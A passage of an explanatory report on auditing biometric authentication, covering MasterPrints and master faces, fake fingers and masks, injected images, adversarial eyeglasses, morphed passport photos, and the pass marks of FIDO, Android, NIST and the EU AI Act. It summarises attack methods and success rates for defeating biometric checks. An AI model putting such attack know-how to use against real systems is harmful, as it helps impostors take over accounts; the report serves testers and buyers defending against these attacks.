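| 0.01% | 0.12 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 29.4 | 22.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 11.4 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 25.3 | 31.4 |

At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the print matched nearly 20 times as many new people on VeriFinger as an ordinary print would. At 0.01%, it matched a much smaller share of new people than of those used in the search. The 1.1% figure represents only four people, so the true share could easily be half or twice that.

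The prints did not transfer well to the other two matchers. On Bozorth3, an older open-source matcher, one print was probably two to four times better than an ordinary fingerprint at an FMR of 0.1%. Bontrager and colleagues describe it as around 30 times better, but they compare the share of people matched with the FMR for a single comparison. Each person has 12 stored prints, so an ordinary print also gets 12 chances to match. A second print, evolved with a generator trained on ink impressions, did much better on Bozorth3, matching 23.1% of people, but matched only 0.8% on Innovatrics.

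All these experiments compared stored images or templates in software, so they don't show how often a moulded copy of such a print would unlock a phone. The phone's sensor may distort the pattern, and a check for fake fingers may reject the copy.

### Several stored prints and several attempts

If a phone enrols n fingers, stores k partial prints of each and allows b attempts, a stranger gets n × k × b comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be:

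1 − (1 − FMR)^(n × k × b)

With an FMR of 0.01%, one finger and 12 stored prints, a single attempt succeeds about 0.12% of the time. Five attempts raise this to 0.6%, and enrolling a second finger raises it to 1.2%, or 120 times the FMR.

The stored prints of one finger overlap, so they are not independent, and the formula somewhat overstates the effect of storing more of them. In the example from Boing Boing, a print that matched 1.4% of partial prints matched 10.6% of people. It would have matched 15.6% if the 12 chances had been independent.

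For attempts, the formula can err in the other direction. Retrying the same finger adds little, but an attacker can bring five different prints, each chosen to match people the others miss. In *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates*, Roy, Memon and colleagues (2018) built such sets, again as lists of minutiae. The table compares their most successful set with five ordinary prints, for people with 12 stored prints each.

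| FMR | Five ordinary prints, by the formula | Five MasterPrints, measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 17.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 47% |
| 1% | 45% | about 95% |

The advantage is largest at the strictest threshold, an FMR of 0.01%, where five MasterPrints succeeded about 29 times as often as the formula predicts for ordinary prints. At the same FMR, success on prints from an optical sensor rose from 7% with one MasterPrint to 33% with five. Five independent attempts with a 7% chance each would have succeeded 30% of the time.

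A manufacturer can reduce the risk by storing fewer prints and choosing them well. Roy, Memon and Ross (2019), in *MasterPrint Attack Resistance*, selected prints that matched the owner's other prints strongly and a bank of 30 known MasterPrints weakly. They started with about 415 overlapping partial prints per finger, far more than a phone would normally collect. Most of the improvement came from storing fewer prints. At an FMR of 0.1%, five MasterPrints matched 32% of fingers when the system stored all the prints, 12% when it stored a few random ones, and 6% when it stored the same number of selected ones.

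Discarding some prints increases false rejections. Roy and colleagues report a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 23% with selected prints and 28% with random ones, and keeping every print gave the lowest rate. They measured the benefit against MasterPrints made with the same technique as those in the bank, so it may be smaller against those made with a different one.

### Faces that match many people

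Master faces seem to exploit crowding among face embeddings. They can't rely on small partial captures, because a phone camera captures the whole face. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that embeddings are unevenly spread, and that a face whose embedding lies in a crowded area falsely matches many of its neighbours. Such a face is an artificial version of what Doddington called a wolf.

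The search for faces works much as it does for fingerprints. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) used StyleGAN and reported that an attacker needs only models available on the internet. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) added a small neural network that predicts which candidates are worth testing. They searched with photos of 4,038 people and tested the best face on 1,711 others. They also built sets of nine faces, removing the people already matched before each new search. The table gives the percentage of people matched.

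| Matcher | One face, random search | One face, their search | Nine faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dlib | 4.7 | 21.6 | 63.9 |
| FaceNet | 9.9 | 16.6 | 43.8 |
| SphereFace | 6.8 | 17.6 | 44.2 |

For FaceNet and SphereFace, the threshold gave an FMR of about 0.1%, so one master face matched more than 160 times as many people as an ordinary stranger's face would. Dlib's higher figures are harder to interpret because Shmelkin and colleagues used its recommended threshold instead of setting one for a known FMR. The results for nine faces are optimistic because the search and the test used the same people.

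Many of the master faces look old. Shmelkin and colleagues note that white men over 60 are common in the photo collection and vary less than younger men, so one face can match more of them. A face that matches 17% of people overall may match a large share of older men and hardly any young women. Testers should therefore report the share matched in each group.

An attacker who could submit embeddings directly might do even better. On Dlib, nine points in the embedding space matched 91.6% of the people used to choose them. Shmelkin and colleagues trained a network to turn these points into pictures, but Dlib's detector found a face in only two of the nine, and the best picture matched about 2% of people. The generator therefore limits what an attacker can achieve with a picture, but this limit doesn't apply if the system accepts embeddings from the user's device.

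### Do master faces work on other matchers?

Shmelkin and colleagues concluded that face authentication is extremely vulnerable. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*. They tested the master faces printed in two earlier papers against three photo collections, using ArcFace and five other matchers from 2019 to 2021. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the faces matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about what an ordinary stranger's face would.

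Both earlier papers had used one of the three collections to create the faces, which did no better on that collection than on the other two. How well the faces work therefore seems to depend on the particular matcher, not on the people in the collection. Published master faces pose little threat to a bank with its own unpublished matcher, but a small company that installs a free matcher is more exposed because attackers can practise on an exact copy.

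But Terhörst and colleagues tested only whether existing inputs transfer to the six matchers. They did not run a new search against those matchers, so their experiment can't show whether one would succeed, and both papers can be right.

They also argue from geometry that a master face will match a smaller share of people as matchers improve. If no two people's embeddings are close enough to match, a master face can match only as many people as fit around it without matching one another. With embeddings of two numbers and their example threshold, that is at most 12.5% of all the people who fit in the space, and with three numbers it is 7.5%. They estimate that the share becomes negligible for embeddings of 128 or 512 numbers.

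Those estimates extrapolate from calculations with three to ten numbers. More importantly, the argument relies on there being none of the crowding that makes master faces possible. Real matchers still accept most identical twins as each other and have much higher FMRs within some groups than others, so their embeddings are not perfectly separated. Each matcher has to be tested to find out how much an attacker could gain from the remaining crowding.

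Master faces may also work when shown to a camera. Nguyen and colleagues printed theirs on plain and photo paper and displayed them on a laptop screen, and the copies generally still matched. None of the systems they tested had presentation attack detection (PAD).

### How to test for them

A perturbation test searches only near existing photos, so it can't be expected to find these inputs. A master face may look natural but be far from every photo in the test set, and a random list of numbers isn't a picture.

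A trial with volunteers is unlikely to find inputs that match many people at once, because a search produces them. To make some of their fingerprints, Bontrager and colleagues had to give the generator numbers averaging more than three standard deviations from those used in training. A large trial may include a few people who match unusually many others, but an attacker can start from those people's faces or fingerprints and alter them to match even more.

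Testing random inputs takes little effort. If the system rejects 30,000 random lists for a user, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it would accept fewer than one in 10,000 for that user. The tester has to repeat this for many users, because an average can hide a few who are exposed. In the voice experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the random forest accepted about 1% of random lists on average but nearly all of them for one user. With random images, testing more users is more informative than testing more images, because the images produce such similar embeddings.

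To test for MasterPrints and master faces, the tester has to run a search against the product's own matcher, using one group of people for the search and another to measure how often the resulting inputs match. The test should use the product's real threshold, number of stored captures and number of permitted attempts. It should also report how often the same number of captures from ordinary strangers would match, because a phone with 12 stored prints and five attempts gives any stranger 60 chances to match. If the search finds nothing, the report should state how many candidates the search tried.

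## Testing with fakes at the sensor and images injected behind it

A printed master face or moulded MasterPrint still has to get past presentation attack detection (PAD), the check that distinguishes a live face or finger from a fake. Testers measure how well PAD works by making fakes and presenting them to the sensor. The international standard for these tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023).

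### How a test with fakes runs

The tester first decides which kinds of fake to try. The standard calls each kind a species, meaning fakes made by the same method but copied from different people. For example, fake fingerprints made from the same material in the same way, each with a different ridge pattern, belong to one species.

The tester then shows the sensor many fakes of each kind, along with live people. iBeta's *Rank One PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) reports 150 attempts with fakes and 50 with live people for each kind of fake, alternating one live attempt with three fakes. The laboratory allowed at most 24 hours per kind. The people whose faces it copied cooperated fully and supplied high-quality pictures, which a thief may not have. ISO/IEC considers it reasonable to assume that attackers always use the best possible fake, because nobody has a good model of how skilled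 attackers are.

The standard defines three main error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one kind that PAD passes as live.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live presentations that PAD rejects as fake.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes of one kind that the whole system accepts, which means that they pass PAD and also match the target.

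A product that rejects everyone has an IAPAR of zero. The 2023 edition therefore added the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate at the same threshold as a measure, on which such a product scores 100%.

If none of 150 attempts with one kind of fake gets through, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% on that kind's success rate. This assumes the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the tester uses ten masks 15 times each, and each mask either always works or never does. The 150 attempts then provide no more evidence than ten would, and the upper limit is about 26%.

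### Why the worst kind of fake matters most

These invented results come from a test with 150 attempts for each of four kinds of fake.

| Kind of fake | Passed PAD (APCER) | Passed PAD and matched (IAPAR) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printed photo | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Replayed video | 3 (2%) | 3 (2%) |
| Mask A | 60 (40%) | 6 (4%) |
| Mask B | 30 (20%) | 27 (18%) |
| All 600 attempts | 93 (15.5%) | 36 (6%) |

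An attacker who knows about mask B will use only that mask and succeed 18% of the time instead of 6%. With five independent attempts, the chance of getting in at least once is 63%. The average also depends on which fakes the tester included. Adding six more kinds of printed photo that never work would reduce the average IAPAR to 2.4% without making mask B any less effective.

Mask A would rank as the greater danger in a test of PAD alone, because it passes twice as often as mask B. But it seldom resembles the target closely enough to match. The buyer should still worry about mask A, because an attacker might be able to improve the likeness.

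The ISO/IEC standard requires separate results for each kind of fake and gives an example comparing two systems. The first detects every fake of nine kinds but none of the tenth, for 90% overall. The second detects 85% of each kind. According to the standard, the first system is worse for security because anyone who discovers the tenth kind can get past it every time. The first would be better only if something else stopped attackers from using that kind, such as a guard who would notice it.

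An APCER above zero proves only that the kind of fake tested can work. A more practised tester might get a much higher rate with the same materials, and even a slight change to the product's hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. An APCER is therefore less likely to carry over to another test than a false match rate (FMR), which should stay about the same if the tester recruits a similar group of volunteers.

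### New fakes and fingerprint PAD

Fingerprint testers have the most kinds of fake to consider. According to ISO/IEC, fakes can differ in material, thickness, moisture, age and manufacture, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of kinds, or "species". A proper statistical test of them would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the resulting error rates would still not apply to fakes made from a new material.

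LivDet is an international competition for fingerprint PAD software. The 2021 competition evaluated 23 algorithms and included a new way of making fakes, which strongly affected the results (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021, *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*). It also tested PAD together with a matcher, because a fake that passes PAD may not match. The 2023 competition made generalisation harder still by including training images from unidentified sensors.

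LivDet is useful for comparing algorithms, but it tests them on stored images. Many products also use sensors that measure properties of the skin that an image doesn't contain. A buyer choosing a fingerprint lock therefore needs that lock tested with fakes, including some kinds that the vendor didn't have during development.

### How 18 face products did in RIVR

The Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), whose face-matching results showed how much more likely similar strangers are to match, also had a PAD track, with results published in March 2026. The track used 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of fake, according to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors. Class A was cheap fakes such as printouts and screen replays, class B included masks and cut-out photos, and class C needed specialised hardware or cost more.

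Twelve of the systems were passive, meaning they analysed pictures already taken. The other six were active and controlled the capture, usually by asking the user to do something such as turn their head. The table shows how many met the department's limits, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

| Type | Systems | Within BPCER limit | Within APCER limit |
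| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Most passive systems were convenient for live people but let too many fakes through. Only one active system and one passive system met every limit. Three companies' results show the trade-offs among the best systems.

| System | Type | BPCER | APCER | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paravision | Passive | about 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds |
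| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io | Active | 6% on iPhones, 3.4% on Android | 0% | under 20 seconds |

Identy.io's system stopped every fake but exceeded the 5% BPCER limit on iPhones. Suppose a bank has 100,000 genuine applicants with iPhones and 100 attackers who each try once. Identy.io's system would reject about 6,000 genuine applicants and stop all the attackers. Paravision's would reject about 500 genuine applicants and let through one or two attackers. The bank might prefer Paravision's, but it would have to limit retries. If each try independently has a 1.7% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 58% chance of getting through.

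Paravision's 2.3 seconds is the time its software took to analyse a picture, while the best active system's 23 seconds covers a whole transaction with a user. The two times are therefore not comparable, although Paravision describes its system as about ten times faster. The label "active" can also mislead. Identy.io's check requires no gestures, according to the company's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), so its advantage over passive systems may come from controlling the camera.

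The next-best passive system after Paravision's had an APCER eight times as high, roughly 14%. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system stopped every class C fake, the most expensive and sophisticated kind, but still exceeded the APCER limit. Cheaper fakes must have defeated it, so a tester who tried only class C fakes would have judged it perfect. Aware's active system stopped all fakes in classes A and B.

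The same had happened in RIVR's forerunner, RIVTD. Four systems stopped all attacks and the median system accepted 2% of screen replays and printouts, the simplest fakes, but one system accepted 88% of them, according to Biometric Update.

A single APCER can also hide a weakness to one kind of fake. If Paravision's 1.7% is an average over, for example, ten kinds of fake with equal numbers of attempts, one kind could be getting through 17% of the time and the rest never. The buyer should ask for the rate for each kind.

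The department published the results under code names, and companies that did well then identified themselves. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the tests now explicitly target generated faces and identity documents. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that RIVR-2 has benchmarks for matching, PAD and deepfake detection, with tougher datasets. The department plans to name the products in RIVR-3, which would let buyers also see which ones did badly.

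### When PAD rejects live people

A dim room can make presentation attack detection (PAD) reject a live face before the matcher returns a result. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive PAD systems on selfies from 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of live people. Volunteers took selfies with staff guidance in office light and in near darkness, and also used an app that took the picture automatically. The averages and medians below cover every combination of system and phone.

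| Condition | Average BPCER | Median BPCER | Systems below 3% on all three phones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office light, with staff | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
| Automatic capture | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

The researchers' statistical model estimates a BPCER of 1.4% for a typical system in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Individual products varied far more. One rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone, 38% using a Google phone and 4% using a Samsung. Testing it only on the Samsung would have missed the high rejection rates on the other two phones.

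The increase with automatic capture may be partly due to the lighting rather than the app, because the light in that room was also warmer and came from a different direction. The low-light comparison is less confounded because staff guided the capture in both conditions.

Howard and colleagues used no fakes in this experiment, so a system that accepted everything would have had a perfect score. The one product that stayed below 3% throughout might simply accept fakes too readily. To find out, a tester would have to show it fakes in the same dim light. An attacker can turn off the lights, and testers can infer little about that case from an APCER measured in a bright office.

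### Images injected behind the sensor

A product can stop every mask and printout and still accept a video file that someone injects behind the camera. The ISO/IEC standard for presentation attack detection (PAD) covers only attacks at the capture device, so a laboratory can follow it without testing any injection attacks.

The European standards body CEN published a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024. It distinguishes the method of injection from the instrument, which is the data injected. For example, the method might be software that imitates a camera, and the instrument might be a deepfake video.

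A product can try to verify that a picture came from the phone's camera, or it can look for signs that the picture is fake. A tester should try these defences separately as well as together. If the deepfake detector catches every video in the test, the tester won't learn whether the product can detect a false camera, and a better video might get through.

CEN has laboratories rate how difficult an attack is to discover and to repeat, based on time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product, access to the product and to the target's biometric data, and how closely anyone is watching. This rating suits injection better than a success rate alone, because someone who has found a way to inject a file can often do it again with little effort, while a mask may work on one attempt and fail on the next. An attack that takes experts three months to discover may take a novice five minutes to repeat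 if the experts share their software.

The specification is provisional, with an initial life of three years, and ISO and IEC have been developing an international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 25456. Laboratories already offer tests based on the European version. iProov, a British vendor, announced in 2025 that its face check had passed one at Ingenium Biometric Laboratories. A pass is evidence only about the attack methods and instruments the laboratory tried. The CEN specification also does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, so a product that relies on signed camera images needs a separate test of the signing.

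Injection bypasses the camera, so an imperceptible perturbation can reach the software intact. Some defences against fake images may also miss a perturbed picture, because a lightly altered selfie of the attacker shows a real, live person and has no paper edge, screen pattern or generated skin to detect.

A laboratory that injects only deepfakes and recordings won't find out whether perturbed pictures work. It should also inject pictures computed to fool both the product's matcher and its presentation attack detection. The tester could then run the same files with the camera check switched off. If they work only with the check off, the product's protection against them depends entirely on keeping injected files out.

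A system that detects physical fakes still needs to be tested with injected images. Identy.io calls injection the fast-growing threat and says its software prevents it, but the 0% APCER in RIVR was measured with fakes shown to a camera.

### Eyeglasses that change who the matcher sees

Some computed attacks still work when presented to a camera, but they are visible. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) confined the whole change to the frames of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. The colours of the frames could change as much as necessary. An onlooker would see the glasses but might take them for an odd fashion choice.

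The researchers had white-box access to the face recognition networks and tested the printed eyeglass frames indoors on members of their own team. Success varied widely with the wearer and the target. With one network, a man wearing the glasses was recognised as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of pictures, but another man was recognised as the actor Clive Owen in only about 16%.

That network chose among ten people, including the wearers. To impersonate Jovovich, the man had to look more like her than like the other nine, himself included. A phone would compare him only with its one enrolled owner. The 88% is therefore strong evidence that a printed pattern can still work when captured by a camera, but a poor estimate of how often such glasses would unlock a phone.

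Neither of the usual tests would find this attack. The change is much too large for a test that limits perturbations to 8/255, and a test with volunteers in ordinary glasses doesn't include the computed pattern. A presentation attack detection (PAD) test might include glasses, but the pattern depends on the wearer, the target and the matcher, so frames made for one product may not work on another. PAD may also accept the wearer because the face behind the frames is live.

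To test a product, an auditor would compute a pattern for eyeglass frames against the product's own matcher and have several people wear the frames in different light. The same people should also wear plain frames of the same shape and frames with a random pattern. If all three pairs cause rejections, the problem is glasses in general, and only an effect specific to the computed pattern would be evidence of an attack.

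### Morphed enrolment photographs

A morph blends photographs of two people so that both can match it. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) described the danger this poses for passports. Ana could hand the clerk a morph of herself and Ben instead of a photo with computed pixel changes.

The way matchers compare embeddings helps to explain why this works. Two strangers' embeddings typically lie about 90 degrees apart. If the morph's embedding lies halfway between Ana's and Ben's, it is 45 degrees from each:

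similarity to either person = cos 45° ≈ 0.71

The ideal morph's similarity of 0.71 (an angle of 45 degrees) is far above ArcFace's threshold of 0.28, which allows about 74 degrees. A real morph won't land exactly halfway, and a new capture of Ben will differ from the photo used to make the morph, but there are 29 degrees to spare. A threshold above 0.71 would reject the ideal morph, but probably many owners too.

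Authorities therefore need software that detects morphs, and NIST tests it. A detector can examine the suspect photo alone or compare it with a trusted second photo, such as one taken at a border gate. In guidelines published in 2025, NIST reported that the best single-photo detectors caught up to 100% of morphs, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos, if they had trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. Detectors with a second photo were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% across different kinds of morphing software.

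An office that can obtain a trusted second photo should probably use it, since it can't know which software a forger chose. Even then, most alarms will be false. Suppose 100 of a million applications contain a morph, and the detector catches 80% of morphs and flags 1% of genuine photos. It will catch 80 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest applicants, or 125 for every morph it finds. Staff would need a quick way to clear those people, such as taking a new photo at the counter. An office that takes every photo itself needs a detector much less, because applicants never supply a file they could have altered.

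## What certification schemes require and what they leave untested

Few buyers can run all these tests themselves, so most rely on a certificate or on the vendor's claim that a product follows the rules. The FIDO Alliance, Android and the US standards laboratory NIST set pass marks for ordinary errors and for fakes, but none requires a test with computed perturbations. The EU's AI Act mentions such inputs but exempts most authentication.

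### The FIDO Alliance's two programmes

The FIDO Alliance certifies biometric components for devices such as phones and, separately, software that compares a selfie with the portrait on an identity document. Its *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the requirements as active. The table gives that version's limits for the false accept rate (FAR), the false reject rate (FRR) and the share of fakes of one kind that the whole system accepts (IAPAR).

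| Programme and level | Minimum test subjects | FAR | FRR | IAPAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device component, 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Device component, 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| Device component, 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Device component, 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Selfie check, 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Selfie check, 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7%, or 5% if the portrait arrives as a digital file | 7% |

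One passage in the requirements sets the stricter FAR limit of 0.01% for device level 2. This is probably a mistake, because 25 people make only 300 pairs, far too few to verify a rate that low.

A product passes on FAR and FRR if the upper bound of an 80% confidence interval is below the limit. For a trial without errors, this bound is about 1.61 divided by the number of attempts, rather than the 3 used in the rule of three. A test of 300 pairs without a false match therefore gives an upper bound of 0.54%, which is enough for a level with a 1% limit. At those levels the vendor must also attest, from its own tests, to a FAR of 1 in 10,000 or better, and the laboratory checks that its results are consistent with the claim. This check is weak because, if the 300 pairs were independent, a product with a true FAR of 1 in 1,000, ten times worse than claimed, would still show no false matches 74%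 of the time.

The laboratory tests six kinds of fake from an easier class and eight from a harder one, using 15 people. Repeated attempts with one person's fake may add little evidence, so even a kind that never succeeds in testing could have a true success rate of up to about 18%. Selfie checks must also accept fewer than 4% of all fakes combined and limit each user to five transactions. If a kind of fake works 7% of the time, an attacker would have a 30% chance of getting in over five independent transactions. Separate FIDO security requirements set the attempt limits for device components.

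The volunteers are adults who have practised with the product and want to succeed. The FIDO Alliance does not require laboratories to test products in surroundings that only raise the false reject rate (FRR), so a certified product may never have been tested in a dim room. The optional demographic check requires an FRR below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. It needs at least 245 people, so a vendor seeking the higher level of selfie certification would have to recruit 145 more than usual.

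For injection attacks, a vendor of selfie checks has to document its protections and the laboratory checks the document, but nobody has to attempt an attack. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reports that the FIDO Alliance has added injection requirements to its device programme, but version 4.1 has them only for selfie checks. In the article, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories warns that injection tests must go beyond a "desk-based review" and that vendors need to repeat them regularly because the attacks change quickly.

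A certificate summarizes the test results in a few numbers. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists iProov's face check at level 1 with a FAR of 0.021%, an FRR of 0.14% and an IAPAR of 0%. The entry doesn't give the number of volunteers or any results for injection attacks, so a buyer should ask for the laboratory's full report.

### Android's classes

Android sorts the face and fingerprint unlocking on phones into three classes. All three require a FAR of 1 in 50,000 and an FRR of 10%, and they differ mainly in how many fakes they may accept. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* gives these limits:

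| Class | All fakes | Easier fakes | Harder fakes | Any one kind | PIN or password required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (strongest) | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% | At least every 72 hours |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | At least every 24 hours, and after 4 idle hours or 3 failed attempts |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | As for Class 2 |

The 40% limit allows a serious weakness even in Class 3. Suppose a tester tries ten kinds of fake equally often, and the phone accepts one of the harder kinds 40% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. The overall rate is 6.7%, so the phone passes. Android strongly recommends a limit of 7% for every kind in Class 3 but doesn't require it.

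The tester moves a fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees to find where it unlocks the phone most reliably, then measures the success rate from that position. A fake counts only if it would match the owner with presentation attack detection (PAD) switched off. The tester must make at least ten attempts for each of at least ten enrolled people. Android recommends trying fakes of people of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups, but sets no separate pass mark for each group.

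Classes 2 and 3, but not Class 1, also require the phone to be designed with a secure pipeline, meaning that an attacker who has taken over the operating system still can't read the raw biometric data or inject false data. A bank that lets customers log in with the phone's own face or fingerprint check should insist on Class 3, because Class 2 can't release the cryptographic keys that protect an app and Class 1 isn't available to apps.

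The Android team acknowledges that its face test mainly covers copies of the owner's face. The test does not cover attacks that use LEDs or patterns that work like master prints. The team knows of no such attack that works on depth cameras, but considers a future one plausible and intends to revise the test if one appears.

### NIST's guidelines and Kantara's criteria

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set rules for US government services, and other organisations use them too. One volume covers logging in, and another covers identity proofing, which means checking who someone is before they get an account.

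| Requirement | Logging in | Identity proofing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False match rate (FMR) | 1 in 10,000 in every demographic group | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Below 5% (recommended) | 1% or lower |
| IAPAR | Below 7% (recommended) | Below 7% for remote checks |
| PAD | Required for faces, recommended for fingerprints | Required for remote checks |
| Failed attempts in a row | 5, then 30-second delays, 50 in total; 10 and 100 with adequate PAD | No limit in the biometric rules |

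The higher attempt limits are generous. If a fake has a 7% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, an attacker has a 52% chance of getting in within the ten tries allowed before any delay. An attacker who instead tries 100 strangers' faces has only about a 1% chance at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. NIST limits the damage by allowing biometrics only together with a physical device, such as the customer's own phone.

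For identity proofing, NIST also requires that error rates for each sex, age group and skin tone be no more than 25% worse than the overall rate, where these characteristics affect performance. This is hard to measure because a tester needs about (1.96 / 0.25)² ≈ 61 false matches to estimate a group's false match rate to within 25% with 95% confidence. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 610,000 independent comparisons, or all the pairs among about 1,100 people in each group.

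The result also depends on which pairs the tester uses. Similar strangers match roughly ten times as often as random ones. If the tester measured the overall rate on random pairs and each group's rate on pairs within that group, almost any matcher would fail. Vendors can't solve this by giving one group a higher threshold, because NIST requires the same threshold for everyone.

NIST goes further than the FIDO Alliance on injection. Providers of remote identity proofing must use technical controls to detect threats such as software that imitates a camera. They must also examine all submitted pictures for signs of manipulation, test their detection software on available forgeries, and tell the organisations relying on it how many it missed. Perturbed selfies are manipulated pictures, so testers could include them, but NIST doesn't require it. For logins, NIST recommends checking the sensor's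 integrity and requires the sensor or device to be authenticated when a central server does the comparison.

The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, turns these rules into criteria that an assessor can check. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara publishes Service Assessment Criteria for Identity Assurance Framework*, Kantara's criteria for identity proofing took effect in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that criteria for logging in followed that summer. Services certified under NIST's previous guidelines can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch. The injection requirements are new, so a buyer should ask which revision a certificate covers.

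### Why the EU's AI Act exempts most authentication

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no error rates or attempt limits. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples"). A provider of a high-risk face matcher would therefore find it hard to justify skipping a perturbation test.

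However, most authentication isn't high-risk under the Act. The biometric category in Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The Act defines biometric verification as a one-to-one check, including authentication. The robustness duties therefore don't normally apply to phone unlocking, door locks or selfie checks.

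A system can still be high-risk for another reason. A fingerprint reader that prevents untrained people from starting a dangerous machine might count as a safety component. Software that also infers a customer's emotions falls under a different part of the biometric category. A bank that searches all its customers' selfies for duplicate accounts can't rely on the exemption for verification. That search probably isn't high-risk either, because the Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and someone taking a selfie is actively involved.

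Under the original Act, the duties for systems in Annex III were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Providers should check the amended text for the date that applies, but a new date doesn't affect the exemption for verification.

The next table compares what the schemes require beyond their pass marks.

| Scheme | Demographic groups | Injection | Perturbations |
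| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIDO Alliance | Optional, false rejections only | Selfie checks: documents only | Absent |
| Android | Recommended when preparing fakes | Secure design for Classes 2 and 3 | Absent |
| NIST, logging in | Required for FMR | Sensor checks, mostly recommended | Absent |
| NIST, identity proofing | Required | Controls and detector tests required | Absent |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | Checks for bias in data | General cybersecurity duty | Countermeasures required where appropriate |

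### An audit plan for a banking app

In this invented example, a bank lets people open accounts through an app. An applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. The bank's server runs presentation attack detection (PAD) on the selfie and compares it with the portrait on the document. The applicant has five tries. The bank bought the matcher from a vendor that also sells it to others.

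If the product has a FIDO certificate for selfie checks, the bank has some evidence on ordinary errors and fakes. Following NIST's rules would add some evidence on injection. No certificate gives the bank results for invisible perturbations or inputs that match many people, and a certification test would probably miss rare combinations of conditions. The audit has to cover all six kinds of failure.

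| Kind of failure | Access needed | Method | Number reported | What a good result does not show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible perturbation | Internals of the matcher and PAD, or at least their scores | Compute changes that survive the app's cropping and fool both parts; score the saved files | Share of image pairs whose decision changes, with the perturbation budget, the threshold and the rate without an attack | That visible changes fail, or that the app works in poor light |
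| Ordinary error | The whole app, and volunteers like the bank's customers | Volunteers use their own phones and documents; compare random and similar strangers | FRR and FMR for each group, with intervals that allow for repeated use of the same people | That rare conditions or deliberate attacks fail |
| Rare plausible condition | Scores and a face simulator, then the whole app | Search for failing conditions, then recruit people who fit them | Failure rate in each condition, and how often it occurs | That the search found every such condition |
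| Wide-matching input | A copy of the exact matcher, and photos of two separate groups of people | Search with one group and test on the other | Share of people matched within five tries, beside the share for ordinary strangers | That a longer search would fail |
| Fake at the sensor | The whole app, and people willing to be copied | Show prints, screens and masks in bright and dim light | IAPAR for each kind of fake, and the highest | That a new kind of fake would fail |
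| Injected image | Modified phones, emulators and the app's connection to the server | Inject recordings, deepfakes and perturbed selfies, with the camera check on and off | Which methods worked, and the effort needed to find and repeat them | That new tools or untested phones would fail |

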